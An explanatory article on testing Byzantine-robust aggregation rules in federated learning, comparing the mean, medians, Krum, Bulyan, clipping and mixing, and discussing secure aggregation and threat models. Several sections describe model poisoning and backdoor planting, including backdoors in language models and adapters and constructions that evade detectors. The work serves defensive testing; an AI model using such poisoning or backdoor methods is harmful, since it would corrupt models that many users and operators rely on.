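# Testing the Robustness of Aggregation Rules in Federated Learning

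## Federated learning and the rules that combine client updates

Federated learning trains one machine learning model on data that stay with many separate owners. Each owner (a client) trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends a central server only the resulting change in the model's parameters. The server combines these changes and sends out the improved model. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the name, with mobile phones as the intended use. For example, a keyboard app can learn to suggest the next word while people's messages stay on their phones. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) reports that Google has since used the method in its Gboard keyboard and Apple in the voice classifier for "Hey Siri". It also lists applications in medicine,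 drug discovery and reinsurance.

The aggregation rule is the function that combines the client updates from one round into a single update to the global model. Most systems use an average, which includes every client's update, even one fabricated to do harm. Since 2017, researchers have proposed many replacements meant to limit the damage from such updates.

### One round of training

Avent and colleagues describe a typical round in five steps.

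1. The server samples some clients from those that qualify. A phone may qualify only while it is idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi.
2. The chosen clients download the current global model and a training program.
3. Each client trains on its own data and computes an update, a vector with one number for every parameter of the model.
4. The server collects the updates, drops the stragglers once enough clients have reported, and applies the aggregation rule.
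5. The server changes the global model by the result, and the next round begins.

Training a model on phones usually takes 500 to 10,000 such rounds, spread over one to ten days.

Step 3 comes in two main versions. In FedSGD (federated stochastic gradient descent) each client computes a single gradient, the direction in which its loss rises fastest, and the server takes one step against the weighted average:

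wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η · Σₖ (Nₖ/N) · gₖ

Here wₜ is the global model at round t, gₖ is client k's gradient at that model, Nₖ is the number of training examples client k has, N is the total across the participating clients, and η is the learning rate.

FedAvg (federated averaging) has each client do more work before it reports. Client k copies wₜ, splits its data into batches of B examples, takes one gradient step per batch, and goes through its data E times. It ends up with a local model wₖ and sends the difference uₖ = wₖ − wₜ. The server then computes

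wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + Σₖ (Nₖ/N) · uₖ

In the original version, the client sends its whole local model instead of an update, and averaging gives the same result either way. If E is 1 and each client treats all its data as one batch, FedAvg is the same as FedSGD. With more local work, FedAvg needs far fewer rounds than FedSGD, 10 to 100 times fewer in the experiments of McMahan and colleagues.

A client that trains for E local epochs on Nₖ examples with batch size B takes E·Nₖ/B local steps. With E = 5 and B = 10, a client with 600 examples takes 300 steps and a client with 6,000 examples takes 3,000. Their updates may have very different lengths even though both clients are honest, so an aggregation rule that judges updates by length or distance may reject an update simply because the client has a lot of data.

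### Institutions, devices and how much they differ

A cross-silo federation consists of a few institutions, such as hospitals or banks. Avent and colleagues put the usual number at 2 to 100. The server can identify each one, and all of them can take part in every round. A cross-device federation consists of up to ten billion phones or other small devices, and the server selects perhaps 50 to 5,000 per round. The server has no identifier for a given device, which will probably take part only once in a training task. In each round, 5% or more of the selected devices drop out before they finish.

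In each round, the server aggregates updates from n clients, of which f are malicious. If all clients take part in every round and the attacker controls the same ones throughout, f stays fixed. If the server samples new clients each round, f varies with the sample. Several rules need a value of f in advance, so the operator has to guess it, and this assumed f may differ from the actual f. Rules that rely on each client's past behaviour are also of little use when the server sees each client only once.

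Honest clients send different updates because their data differ. One person's phone does not represent the population, and some people produce far more data than others. The literature calls such data non-IID (not independent and identically distributed) and the degree of difference heterogeneity. *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) measures heterogeneity as the average squared distance between each honest client's gradient and the mean honest gradient, and assumes it never exceeds some bound G². The paper also restates an earlier result that no training method can guarantee an error (the squared length of the remaining gradient) below the order of (f/n)·G² for every federation within that bound. This limit arises because a server can hardly tell a malicious client from an honest one with unusual data.

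### Malicious clients

A malicious client may send any update. Such clients are called Byzantine, a term that *ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025) traces to a 1982 paper on distributed computing by Leslie Lamport and colleagues. The term also covers clients with broken hardware or buggy software. Malicious clients are the worst case because the theory usually assumes they can collude and see everyone else's updates before choosing their own.

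Attacks can be classified by method and by goal. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts a client's training data, for instance by swapping labels, and the client then trains normally. In model poisoning, the attacker alters the update itself. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) ranks data poisoners as much weaker adversaries, because the client still runs the normal training code on the corrupted data.

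An untargeted attack aims to lower the model's accuracy in general. A backdoor attack aims to make the model err only on inputs the attacker has chosen, such as images with a small sticker in one corner, without lowering its accuracy on ordinary inputs. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses "Byzantine attack" only for untargeted attacks, but in aggregation theory a Byzantine client may have either aim.

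### The average, and what replaces it

González and colleagues credit two papers with formalising the problem. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, showed that averaging cannot tolerate a single malicious client and proposed a rule that can. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, then asked how accurate the model can be under attack. They point out that a server that always returned zero would be immune to every attack but would learn nothing.

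The mean has the form Σᵢ λᵢuᵢ. In the unweighted version every λᵢ is 1/n; in the weighted version, the one in FedAvg, λᵢ is the client's share of the examples. It assumes that every client is honest. The weighted version also needs each client's example count, which the server cannot check because the data never leave the client. The proof that it fails takes one line. If client n wants the output to be some vector U, it sends

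uₙ = (U − Σ λᵢuᵢ) / λₙ, with the sum over the other clients,

and the output is U. Any rule that adds up the updates with fixed non-zero weights has this flaw.

A small example helps to compare the rules. It has a model with one parameter and seven clients with equal weight. Six clients are honest and send updates of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 2.2, which average 1.2. The client that sends 2.2 has unusual data. The seventh client is malicious and sends −14.2 so that the mean of all seven updates is −1 and the model moves backwards.

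The coordinate-wise median sorts the n values of each parameter and returns the middle one, which is 1.0 in the example. It does not require a value for f. The trimmed mean also treats each parameter separately. It drops the b largest and b smallest values and averages the remaining n − 2b. The operator must choose b, which should be at least f and below n/2, as *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019) notes. With b = 1, the example again gives 1.0, because trimming removes the attacker's value at one end and the unusual honest client's value at the other.

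Both rules therefore miss the honest average by 0.2, mostly because the honest values are skewed and the middle of a skewed set differs from its mean. The attacker has little effect on this error. For the median, Yin and colleagues assume for this reason that honest gradients have bounded variance and bounded skewness in every coordinate. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022), summarising their conditions, describes a common alternative assumption, that each coordinate is sub-exponential, which roughly means that extreme values are very rare.

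Their error bounds assume that n clients each hold M examples and that a share α of the clients is malicious. For strongly convex losses (bowl-shaped ones with a single minimum), training with the trimmed mean has an error of order α/√M + 1/√(Mn), ignoring logarithmic factors and the number of parameters. The first term is the bias that malicious clients can cause, and the second is ordinary sampling noise. No method can achieve a better order. The median has an extra error term of order 1/M, which matters when each client has little data.

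### Rules that compare whole updates

Krum, proposed by Blanchard and colleagues, compares whole update vectors. It selects the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to its nearest neighbours and ignores distant updates. If the sum included every update, two colluding clients could control the selection. One could send a very distant update to shift the mean of all the updates, and the other could send that mean, which would have the smallest sum.

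1. For each update uᵢ, find the n − f − 2 other updates closest to it.
2. Add up the squared distances to them. The sum is the score of uᵢ.
3. Return the update with the lowest score.

In the example, with f = 1, each client has four neighbours. The update 1.0 scores 0.10, the honest outlier 2.2 scores 5.34 and the attacker's update scores about 918, so Krum returns 1.0. Krum takes f as an input and requires n > 2f + 2. It assumes honest updates are independent draws from one distribution around the true gradient, with a spread that is small relative to the gradient's length. It compares every pair of updates, so the server's computation grows with n².

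Krum uses one update and discards the rest, which wastes most of the honest clients' work. Multi-Krum averages several updates, and there are two versions of it. Blanchard and colleagues select an update with Krum, remove it from the pool and repeat until they have m updates, which requires n − m > 2f + 2. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) computes the scores once and averages the q updates with the lowest scores, where q can be as large as n − f. With seven clients and f = 1, the repeated version can average at most two updates and the single-pass version up to six. In this example, those six are all the honest updates, and their average is exactly 1.2.

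The 2022 paper also uses n − f − 1 neighbours instead of n − f − 2. In the example, Krum chooses 1.2 instead of 1.0 when it adds up squared distances to five neighbours instead of four. A complete description of a test therefore specifies which version of Krum was used.

Multi-Krum was popular well before its theory was settled. In *Byzantine Machine Learning*, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) say that practitioners often prefer it to Krum because it gives better results. They also claim to give the first proof that it is robust. That claim needs qualifying, because the 2022 paper had already proved a resilience property for a slightly altered version of Multi-Krum, and Blanchard and colleagues had sketched a proof for their own version.

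The geometric median is the point v that minimises the sum of unsquared distances Σᵢ ‖v − uᵢ‖. Because the distances are not squared, a distant update pulls on v no harder than a near one. v has no closed formula, so the server approximates it by repeated reweighting (the Weiszfeld algorithm). The rule does not require a value for f, but it assumes that most clients are honest and that the honest clients' updates lie close together. With a single parameter, the geometric median is the ordinary median, so the result is again 1.0.

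All the rules that measure total distance have a weak point in large models. Honest updates with millions of parameters are far apart in total even when they nearly agree on each one, so an attacker can put a big error into one parameter and still look like a close neighbour. Bulyan deals with this by filtering twice. *FedGraM* (2025) gives the procedure:

1. Run a base rule such as Krum or the geometric median, and move the update closest to its output into a selected set. Repeat until the set holds n − 2f updates.
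2. For each parameter, take the median of the selected values and average the n − 4f values closest to it.

Bulyan makes the same assumptions about honest updates as its base rule, and its second step also needs honest values to be close together for each parameter. It requires f, the number of malicious clients to tolerate, as an input, and it needs many honest clients. With 20 clients and f = 4, it selects 12 updates and then averages only four values per parameter. With f = 5, it would have no values left to average.

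### Clipping, and a reference on the server

Clipping keeps every update and limits how much any of them can do. Norm clipping shortens each update that is longer than a radius τ to length τ, then averages:

(1/n) · Σᵢ uᵢ · min(1, τ/‖uᵢ‖)

Each client's contribution to the sum can then move the result by at most τ/n. The operator must choose τ, on the assumption that honest updates are seldom longer. With τ = 2, the result in the example is 0.71. The attacker can still contribute an update of length τ in the wrong direction.

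Centred clipping measures length from a guess v of the honest average instead of from zero. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, write one step of it as

v + (1/n) · Σᵢ (uᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖uᵢ − v‖)

and setting v to zero brings back norm clipping. It must be told τ and v, and it assumes that v is a decent guess, so that honest updates fall mostly within τ of it. With v = 1 and τ = 2 the example gives 0.89. The server can repeat the step, using each output as the next guess.

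*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020), which introduced the rule, tried radii of 0.1, 10 and 1,000 with one, three and five repetitions and found the final accuracy very stable. These tests used only one set-up, so they don't show how sensitive the rule is elsewhere. The paper also pairs the rule with worker momentum, in which each client sends a running average of its recent gradients. A bank that takes part repeatedly can keep such an average, but a phone that takes part once has no earlier gradients to include.

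A last family of rules gives the server some data of its own. In FLTrust, as Khan and colleagues describe it, the server computes an update on a small dataset that it trusts and gives each client a trust score sᵢ based on how similar the client's update is to the server's. The aggregate is then a weighted average of the general form Σ sᵢuᵢ / Σ sᵢ. The server doesn't need a value of f or a majority to identify the honest group. It depends instead on its dataset, which must be reasonably typical of the clients' data for honest updates to resemble the server's. People often choose federated learning precisely because nobody can collect such data centrally.

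### Mixing updates before aggregation

Heterogeneity can make many of these rules fail even when there is no attacker. Karimireddy and colleagues give an example in which an odd number of clients alternately hold +1 and −1. The true mean is close to 0, but Krum, the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median all return +1 or −1. The researchers then trained a classifier on MNIST handwritten digits with 20 honest clients, using data where each digit was rarer than the one before. When every client had a similar mix of digits, all the rules reached at least 97.7% accuracy. When the mixes differed, averaging still reached 98.75%, but Krum fell to 89.90%, the geometric median to 82.60% and the coordinate-wise median to 80.36%. The models trained with these three rules had learned the two or three most common digits and ignored the rest. Centred clipping lost no accuracy, reaching 98.78%.

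Pre-aggregation tries to repair this by making the updates more alike before the rule sees them. Bucketing, from the same paper, works as follows.

1. Shuffle the n updates at random.
2. Split them into buckets of s and average each bucket.
3. Feed the bucket averages to the aggregation rule.

With s updates per bucket, the expected squared distance between honest buckets is smaller by a factor of s. However, one malicious update corrupts its whole bucket. If three of 20 clients are malicious and s = 2, up to three of the ten buckets are bad, which can raise the malicious share from 15% to 30%. The operator must choose s, and a sensible choice depends on how many malicious clients to expect. The analysis assumes that honest updates are independent and that the average distance between them is bounded.

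Nearest-neighbour mixing, from Allouah and colleagues, is deterministic. It replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates closest to it, including itself, and passes the n mixed vectors to the aggregation rule. It requires f as an input. In the example, every honest client's six nearest updates are the six honest ones, so all six become 1.2, while the attacker's becomes −1.53. The median of the mixed values is 1.2, which is the honest average; the median without mixing gave a different value. The example favours the method, because an attacker who stayed close to the honest group would be mixed in with it. Allouah and colleagues prove that, for any f below n/2 and bounded heterogeneity, mixing brings Krum and both medians to the best achievable order of error. They criticise bucketing because an unlucky shuffle undermines its worst-case guarantee.

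The table sets out what each method needs and what it returns for the seven updates, where the honest average is 1.2.

| Rule | Must be told | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | nothing (weighted: example counts) | −1.0 |
| Coordinate-wise median | nothing | 1.0 |
| Trimmed mean, b = 1 | b, at least f | 1.0 |
| Krum, f = 1 | f | 1.0 |
| Multi-Krum, single pass, six updates | f and the number to average | 1.2 |
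| Geometric median | nothing | 1.0 |
| Bulyan over the geometric median, f = 1 | f and a base rule | 1.0 |
| Norm clipping, τ = 2 | τ | 0.71 |
| Centred clipping, v = 1, τ = 2 | τ and v | 0.89 |
| FLTrust | a trusted dataset | depends on that dataset |
| Bucketing, then a rule | s, plus the rule's own settings | depends on the shuffle |
| Nearest-neighbour mixing, then median, f = 1 | f | 1.2 |

### What the platforms ship

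Little of this has reached the software that people use to run federations. In March 2026, Chen and colleagues compiled a table of 14 platforms from industry and universities. All 14 offer FedAvg, but only three list a robust aggregation rule: IBM FL has Krum, Alibaba's FedScope has Bulyan and Krum among others, and Flower has Bulyan and Krum. For the other eleven, including Google's TensorFlow Federated and WeBank's FATE, the column for security guarantees reads "N/A". Chen and colleagues attribute the low uptake to the complexity of many defences and the extra computation and infrastructure they require. The table gives each platform only one line, and the software may have changed since, so an operator should check which rules the installed version includes.

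Seven of the 14 also list secure aggregation, cryptography that lets the server learn only the sum of the clients' updates. The server can then compute a mean but cannot sort values or measure distances between clients, which rules out both medians, the trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan in their plain form. IBM FL and Flower each list both secure aggregation and Krum, but an operator who wants to use them together would need to check whether that works.

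## Why testing the trained model does not test the aggregation rule

High accuracy on fresh data does not show that the aggregation rule used to train a model can withstand attack. Teams already approve models with roughly this kind of test. In the workflow that Avent and colleagues describe, engineers run several training tasks with different settings, compare the resulting models on standard datasets or held-out clients, and put the best one through manual checks, a live trial against the old model and a staged release. These steps examine the model without changing what the clients send to the server, so they do not test the aggregation rule under attack.

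An aggregation rule defines an output for every possible set of n client updates, but a training run evaluates it only on the sets that arrive during that run. If every client was honest, the finished model contains no information about how the rule would have handled hostile updates.

### Ten clients and three rules

This example again uses a model with one parameter. Nine honest clients send 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.2, which average 1.0, and a tenth client is malicious. The table gives the output of three aggregation rules. The trimmed mean drops the lowest and highest values.

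| Rule | Honest clients only | Tenth sends −50 | Tenth sends 0.8 | Range the tenth can reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.0 | −4.1 | 0.98 | unlimited |
| Median | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 only |
| Trimmed mean | 1.0 | 0.975 | 0.975 | 0.975 to 1.025 |

When all clients are honest, the three rules produce exactly the same model, so no test of that model can show which rule was used. Yet a single update of −50 reverses the direction of training under the mean and has little effect under the other two.

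The operator needs the last column most, and filling it in requires no training. The mean is 0.9 plus a tenth of whatever the malicious client sends, so it has no limit. If the client sends a value below 0.8, the trimmed mean discards it along with the highest value, 1.2. The remaining eight values average 0.975, so the trimmed mean can't go below that. By the same reasoning, it can't go above 1.025.

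Unlike −50, an update of 0.8 is indistinguishable from an honest one under any rule, because an honest client also sent 0.8. It harms the trimmed mean as much as −50 did, leaving it slightly further from 1.0 than the plain mean. The median is unchanged only because three honest clients happened to send 1.0. If the honest values had all differed, the median would have moved slightly too.

An error of 0.025 on an update of 1.0 only slows training down. The same error matters more for a parameter on which the honest clients' updates roughly cancel out. If we subtract 1 from every number, the honest values run from −0.2 to 0.2 and average zero. The malicious client sends −0.2, and the trimmed mean returns −0.025. Over 100 such rounds, the parameter drifts by −2.5, although no single round looks unusual. In real training, honest clients' updates would counteract the drift once it raised their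 loss, so the sum overstates the damage to ordinary accuracy. They would probably counteract a backdoor less, because honest clients have few or no examples of the attacker's chosen inputs.

A malicious hospital in a cross-silo federation can repeat its attack in every round, whereas a malicious phone may get one chance. Avent and colleagues therefore think that an attacker with one client may be insignificant among devices but have enormous impact among institutions. Whether this makes the plain mean safe in very large federations depends on how many clients an attacker can control.

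### What an ordinary test set misses

Even if a malicious client took part and the rule let its update through, the finished model may still score well. Avent and colleagues describe a classifier that an attacker has trained to label green cars as birds. It classifies everything else correctly, so the backdoor may not show up in its overall accuracy or in its accuracy on each client's data.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that buys a loan classifier and checks it on a random sample of applications. The seller has built it to approve anyone who changes a few digits of the application in a secret way. Random checks miss this because such applications hardly ever occur by chance. If one input in 100,000 triggers a backdoor, a test set of 10,000 has about a 10% chance of containing at least one, and one error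 would lower the measured accuracy by a hundredth of a percentage point.

Whether the trained model is compromised also depends on when the attack happens. According to Avent and colleagues, a single poisoned round can be enough to plant a backdoor, and in one line of experiments, on models that learn to adapt quickly to new tasks, such backdoors lasted for tens of rounds. A full training run may have thousands. A rule could therefore let in a backdoor early on and still produce a clean model, because later honest updates gradually removed it. If the same attacker struck near the end of the next run, the same rule might produce a compromised model.

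Operators usually run training more than once, because they try several variants of a model before choosing one and retrain as data change. Approving a model covers only one set of parameters, but a weak aggregation rule stays on the server and is open to the same attack in every later round.

### Robustness to altered inputs

A robustness score may not test the aggregation rule either, because the word "robustness" has several meanings. *A Survey for Federated Learning Evaluations* (Chai, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses it for a system's ability to cope with uneven devices, networks and data, and lists protection against poisoning separately, as model security. Elsewhere in machine learning, it often means resistance to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly so that an already trained model gives the wrong output. For example, changing a few pixels can make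 a model misclassify a photograph it had classified correctly, without a person noticing any difference.

A model can be vulnerable to altered inputs even if no attacker interfered with its training. Avent and colleagues note that such attacks often reduce normally trained image classifiers to zero accuracy on standard benchmarks. The usual remedy is adversarial training, which includes altered inputs in the training data. In a federation, the clients would do this training, and the server's aggregation rule would not change. A federation of honest clients that combines adversarial training with the plain mean may produce a model that passes a test on altered inputs, yet one hostile client could still ruin the next training run. A federation that uses the median and ordinary training may withstand that client but produce a model that fails the test.

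The trained model's robustness to altered inputs and the aggregation rule's robustness to malicious clients interact. A malicious client can try to undermine adversarial training, or to make the model vulnerable to one particular alteration. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if a backdoor is undetectable, nobody can efficiently distinguish a robust classifier from a backdoored copy in which every input has an adversarial example. A poor score on altered inputs may therefore result from an attack during training or from normal training alone, and a good score doesn't rule out an attack.

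### Why a good rule does not guarantee a safe model

Showing that an aggregation rule is robust does not show that the trained model is robust either. Theorists bound a rule's error in a single round relative to the spread of the honest updates. Such a bound limits how far the output can move, but not in which direction. In a model with millions of parameters, a small movement in certain directions may change the answers for a few rare inputs without changing the others.

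Avent and colleagues report an experiment in which attackers with 10% of the devices planted a backdoor even though the server ran anomaly detectors. The poisoned updates looked like ordinary ones and mostly behaved like them. They add that defences against untargeted attacks often fail against backdoors. Clipping the updates and adding noise to the aggregate had some early success, but other researchers then defeated this defence with backdoors built from inputs that are rare in the clients' data. The bounds also depend on assumptions about honest updates that often do not hold in real training.

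The bound is still useful. The ten-client table shows why an operator should prefer the median to the mean, which no trained model could have shown. But to learn the consequences of an error of 0.025 repeated over a whole run with real data, the operator has to train models under attack.

### Auditing the finished model instead

One could reasonably object that testing the trained model is enough, because users receive the model and never use the aggregation rule. If an auditor could reliably find and remove any backdoor in a finished model, a weak rule would at worst waste some of the operator's training. Whether testing the model is enough depends on how good such audits are.

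The largest public trial is TrojAI, a programme started in 2020 by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. Teams submitted detectors, and government testers ran them on hidden collections of clean and backdoored models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 round on large language models in which the best detector from each of four teams separated the two groups perfectly. All the backdoors in that round worked more than 95% of the time. The testers then tried the same four detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors. Results varied widely, and the worst detector did about as well as guessing.

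Twelve models is a small sample, and weak backdoors don't always escape detection. In an earlier round on question answering, the backdoors in the extra models were far weaker than those in the official set, yet the typical detector's score fell by less than 0.05 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Weak backdoors still deserve attention in federated learning, because when the server mixes an attacker's few updates with many honest ones, the resulting backdoor may well be weak.

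TrojAI's teams also worked under easier conditions than an operator would, because they had collections of reference models for tuning their detectors. Reese and colleagues say that the detectors easily overfitted to these models and were highly sensitive to changes in learning rate or number of epochs. Clean models triggered false alarms when they had learned accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. Reese and colleagues call removing a backdoor without damaging the model "an unsolved scientific problem".

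Published success rates also need caution. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that 73% test only on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two collections of small images, and only 58% consider an attacker who knows the defence. In their own trial, three detectors caught successful attacks that used a simple visible patch but missed Narcissus, an attack that leaves the training labels correct. Repair methods did worse, and on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, only one of those tested suppressed the backdoors and kept the model useful. That method works on the training data before training begins, which a federated server can't do. They ran every defence with its default settings, so some might do better with tuning.

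Some detectors hold up against an attacker who knows how they work. *Assimilation Matters* (2025) tests one for models that combine images and text. The attacker knows which internal trace the detector looks for and trains the model to suppress it, but the detector still identifies 97.5% of the backdoored models in the reported setting. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) studies a detector for small add-ons to language models, but it assumes that the attacker doesn't adapt to the detector and leaves open how well the detector works when the attacker does.

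Many audits are harder in federated learning because they need data like the clients'. Neural Cleanse, a widely used detector, searches for a small pattern that would push inputs into each class and flags a class if its pattern is suspiciously small. *BadPromptFL* (2025) ran it with 500 local images, which a real server would seldom have, and it still did not detect a backdoor that malicious clients had planted through federated training. Searching class by class is also slow. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) puts the time at over eight days for a model with 250 classes.

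Pruning deletes the parts of a network that seem to carry the backdoor. *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning* (2024) compared a centrally trained backdoored model with a federated one and concluded that pruning alone may not work well on the federated one. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) tries to get around the lack of data by having clients jointly train a generator, which is then used to clean the finished model. But the server has to aggregate the generator's parameters from the same clients, so a malicious client can corrupt the generator too, and the audit itself depends on an aggregation rule.

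An audit of the trained model can find a backdoor only after training has finished. *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis* (2025) points out that a backdoor discovered this late makes all the earlier work worthless. Finding a backdoor in the parameters also does not identify the client that planted it, and that client may join the next run.

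Theory gives the objection some support. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers backdoors that an attacker plants purely through the labels of poisoned training data. Kaneko proves that an auditor can always reconstruct the condition that triggers such a backdoor, given full access to the model and as many labelled examples of triggering and ordinary inputs as the attacker used. The auditor runs the attacker's own training procedure on those examples and obtains a second model that reacts to the same inputs. But an auditor who doesn't yet know whether there is a backdoor has no such examples. The result also doesn't cover an attacker who changes parameters directly.

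Audits are most limited when an attacker changes the model directly. Goldwasser and colleagues construct backdoors that no efficient test can detect, even with access to all the parameters, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. Their constructions apply to simple kinds of model and assume the attacker runs the whole training. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) makes a similar hardness assumption and hides a backdoor in a sparse change to a model's parameters. Three existing detectors, including Neural Cleanse, had only a limited and inconsistent advantage over guessing.

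A client in a federation doesn't normally have a trainer's control over the parameters. Under the plain mean it can come close, because a well-informed client can dictate the aggregate, and the last round's aggregate determines the finished model. A rule that bounds each client's influence prevents this, though a small hidden change may still fit within the bound. The aggregation rule therefore partly determines how much an audit of the trained model can catch, so an operator who relies on the audit still has to test the rule.

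## Fixing what is tested and what the attacker can do

The same aggregation rule can pass one test and fail another because the testers ran it with different server code or assumed a different attacker. Before starting, a tester needs to write down which parts of the system the test includes and what the attacker wants, knows and controls.

### The steps around the rule

Besides applying an aggregation rule, a server usually takes other steps, such as weighting the updates, clipping them, adding noise or passing the aggregate through an optimiser. Each step changes how much damage an attacker can do, so the test should include every step the real server runs, in the same order.

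Weighting clients by sample size is the easiest step to exploit. Suppose ten clients hold 100 examples each and one of them claims to hold 9,000. Its weight in the average rises from 10% to 91%, and a test with equal weights would miss this. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) found in *Back to the Drawing Board* that limiting the size of each client's dataset was a highly effective defence against untargeted data poisoning. A client with altered software could ignore such a limit, but the server can still cap the weight it gives to any one client.

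The order of clipping and aggregation also matters. If the server clips updates before running Krum, it changes the distances that Krum compares. If it clips the aggregate afterwards, Krum selects the same update as it would without clipping, and clipping only limits the damage if that update is bad.

Many systems add random noise for differential privacy, a guarantee that the trained model reveals little about any one person or client. Chen and colleagues list it for 12 of the 14 platforms in their table. Noise added to the aggregate does not affect the aggregation rule, though it can hide a small attack's effect on measured accuracy. If each client instead adds noise with standard deviation s to each of the d parameters in its update, the expected squared distance between two honest updates grows by 2ds². With a million parameters and s = 0.001, the increase is 2, which may exceed the squared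 distance caused by differences in the clients' data.

The server's optimiser determines how long a corrupted aggregate keeps affecting the server's steps. With momentum of 0.9, the server adds 90% of its previous step to each new one, so 35% of a corrupted aggregate is still in the step ten rounds later, even if every client since then was honest. Optimisers such as Adam also rescale each parameter's update by the size of its recent changes, which can enlarge a small malicious change to a parameter that honest clients hardly move.

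The clients' own training belongs in the description as well. Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, prove that with a good aggregation rule and small enough steps, the lasting error from malicious clients is of order

(f/n) · (σ²/K + G²)

where σ² is the variance of the noise in a client's gradients, K is the number of local steps and G² is the bound on heterogeneity. More local steps average out the noise, which leaves an attacker less room to hide. In their experiments, raising K from 5 to 35 improved accuracy under the stronger attacks. A test with a single local step can therefore make a rule look weaker than it would be in a system that uses many.

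### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation restricts the choice of rule more than any other part of the system. In the usual design, each pair of clients agrees on a random mask, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts. If two clients have updates of 0.9 and 1.1 and a mask of 37, the server receives 37.9 and −35.9. These still add up to 2.0, but neither number reveals anything about the client that sent it. Real systems ensure this by using arithmetic that wraps around at a limit, which makes each masked number completely random.

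If the second client is malicious and uses −14.2 instead of 1.1, the server receives 37.9 and −51.2, which add up to −13.3. The sum may look suspicious, but the server can't identify which client caused it. Without the individual updates, the server can't use the median or Krum. It also can't use norm clipping, which shortens long updates, or FLTrust, which compares each update with a trusted reference. Honest clients can clip their own updates before masking them, but a malicious client can skip that step. The server could reject any round with a suspicious sum, but then one malicious client could block every round it joined.

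One compromise is to run secure aggregation separately in several groups and apply a robust rule to the group averages. As with bucketing, one malicious client corrupts its whole group's average. The server also learns more than it would from a single sum.

Newer protocols restore some checks by having clients prove facts about their hidden updates with zero-knowledge proofs, which reveal nothing beyond the truth of the statement. *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2023) has each client prove that its update is no longer than a set bound. This limits length as norm clipping does, but the server rejects a long update instead of shortening it. *EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2022) allows any public check on a single update, such as a length limit or similarity to a reference, and excludes updates that fail. *ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2022) also supports length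 limits. These checks look at one update at a time, so they do not make it possible to use the median or Krum, which compare clients with one another.

A length limit also leaves the attacker free to choose the direction. If ten clients each send an update of length τ and the eight honest ones agree completely, two malicious clients pushing the opposite way only reduce the average from τ to 0.6τ. But honest updates partly cancel out when clients have different data. If the honest average has length 0.2τ, two malicious clients pushing against it change the overall average to −0.04τ, and training moves backwards. A test of such a system should therefore include malicious updates that are exactly as long as the limit allows.

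Some published attacks multiply the malicious update by a large factor and rely on secure aggregation to hide it. Chen and colleagues object that more than half of the industrial platforms do not use secure aggregation. In their table, five of the nine industrial platforms don't list it, but three of those five list homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compute on encrypted data and may also hide individual updates. The tester should check which of these features the operator has switched on, because a test of Krum on plain updates is weak evidence of how a system will behave with secure aggregation.

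All of this assumes that the server is honest. A dishonest server can ignore the aggregation rule and distribute any model, so this threat needs a separate test. Privacy attacks, in which someone tries to recover the clients' data from their updates or from the model, also need separate tests.

### What the attacker wants and knows

An untargeted attacker can succeed without ruining the model. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the example of a company that lowers a competitor's accuracy from 85% to between 78% and 82%. The competitor may never find out, because it has no attack-free training run to compare with and may assume 80% is the best it can achieve. The tester should therefore decide in advance how large a loss counts as a successful attack. For a backdoor, the description of the attack must specify the chosen inputs and the output the attacker wants.

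Shejwalkar and colleagues list eight combinations of access, knowledge and timing for untargeted attacks and consider only two of them practical. In one, the attacker corrupts the data on some clients once, before training starts, and never examines the global model. In the other, the attacker breaks into the clients' software, reads the global model whenever the server selects one of them, and crafts a new update each time.

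Testers should normally assume that the attacker knows the aggregation rule and its settings. Many rules are public and several come with open-source software, so secrecy offers little protection. Shejwalkar and colleagues also give their attacker the exact clipping radius.

Testers disagree more about whether the attacker knows the honest updates. Worst-case tests assume it does. Chen and colleagues call this impractical, because the attacker would have to wait for the slowest honest client to finish before computing its own update, and might then miss the server's deadline. Their malicious clients can use only their own data and one another's earlier updates.

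Whether a rule appears robust can depend on whether the attacker knows the honest updates. In *Quantifying and Enhancing the Security of Federated Learning*, Shejwalkar (2023) tested DnC (divide-and-conquer), a rule that looks for outliers along the direction in which the updates vary most, on FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters from thousands of writers. With 20% malicious clients, DnC failed to stop the attacks when the attacker knew the honest updates but withstood all of them otherwise.

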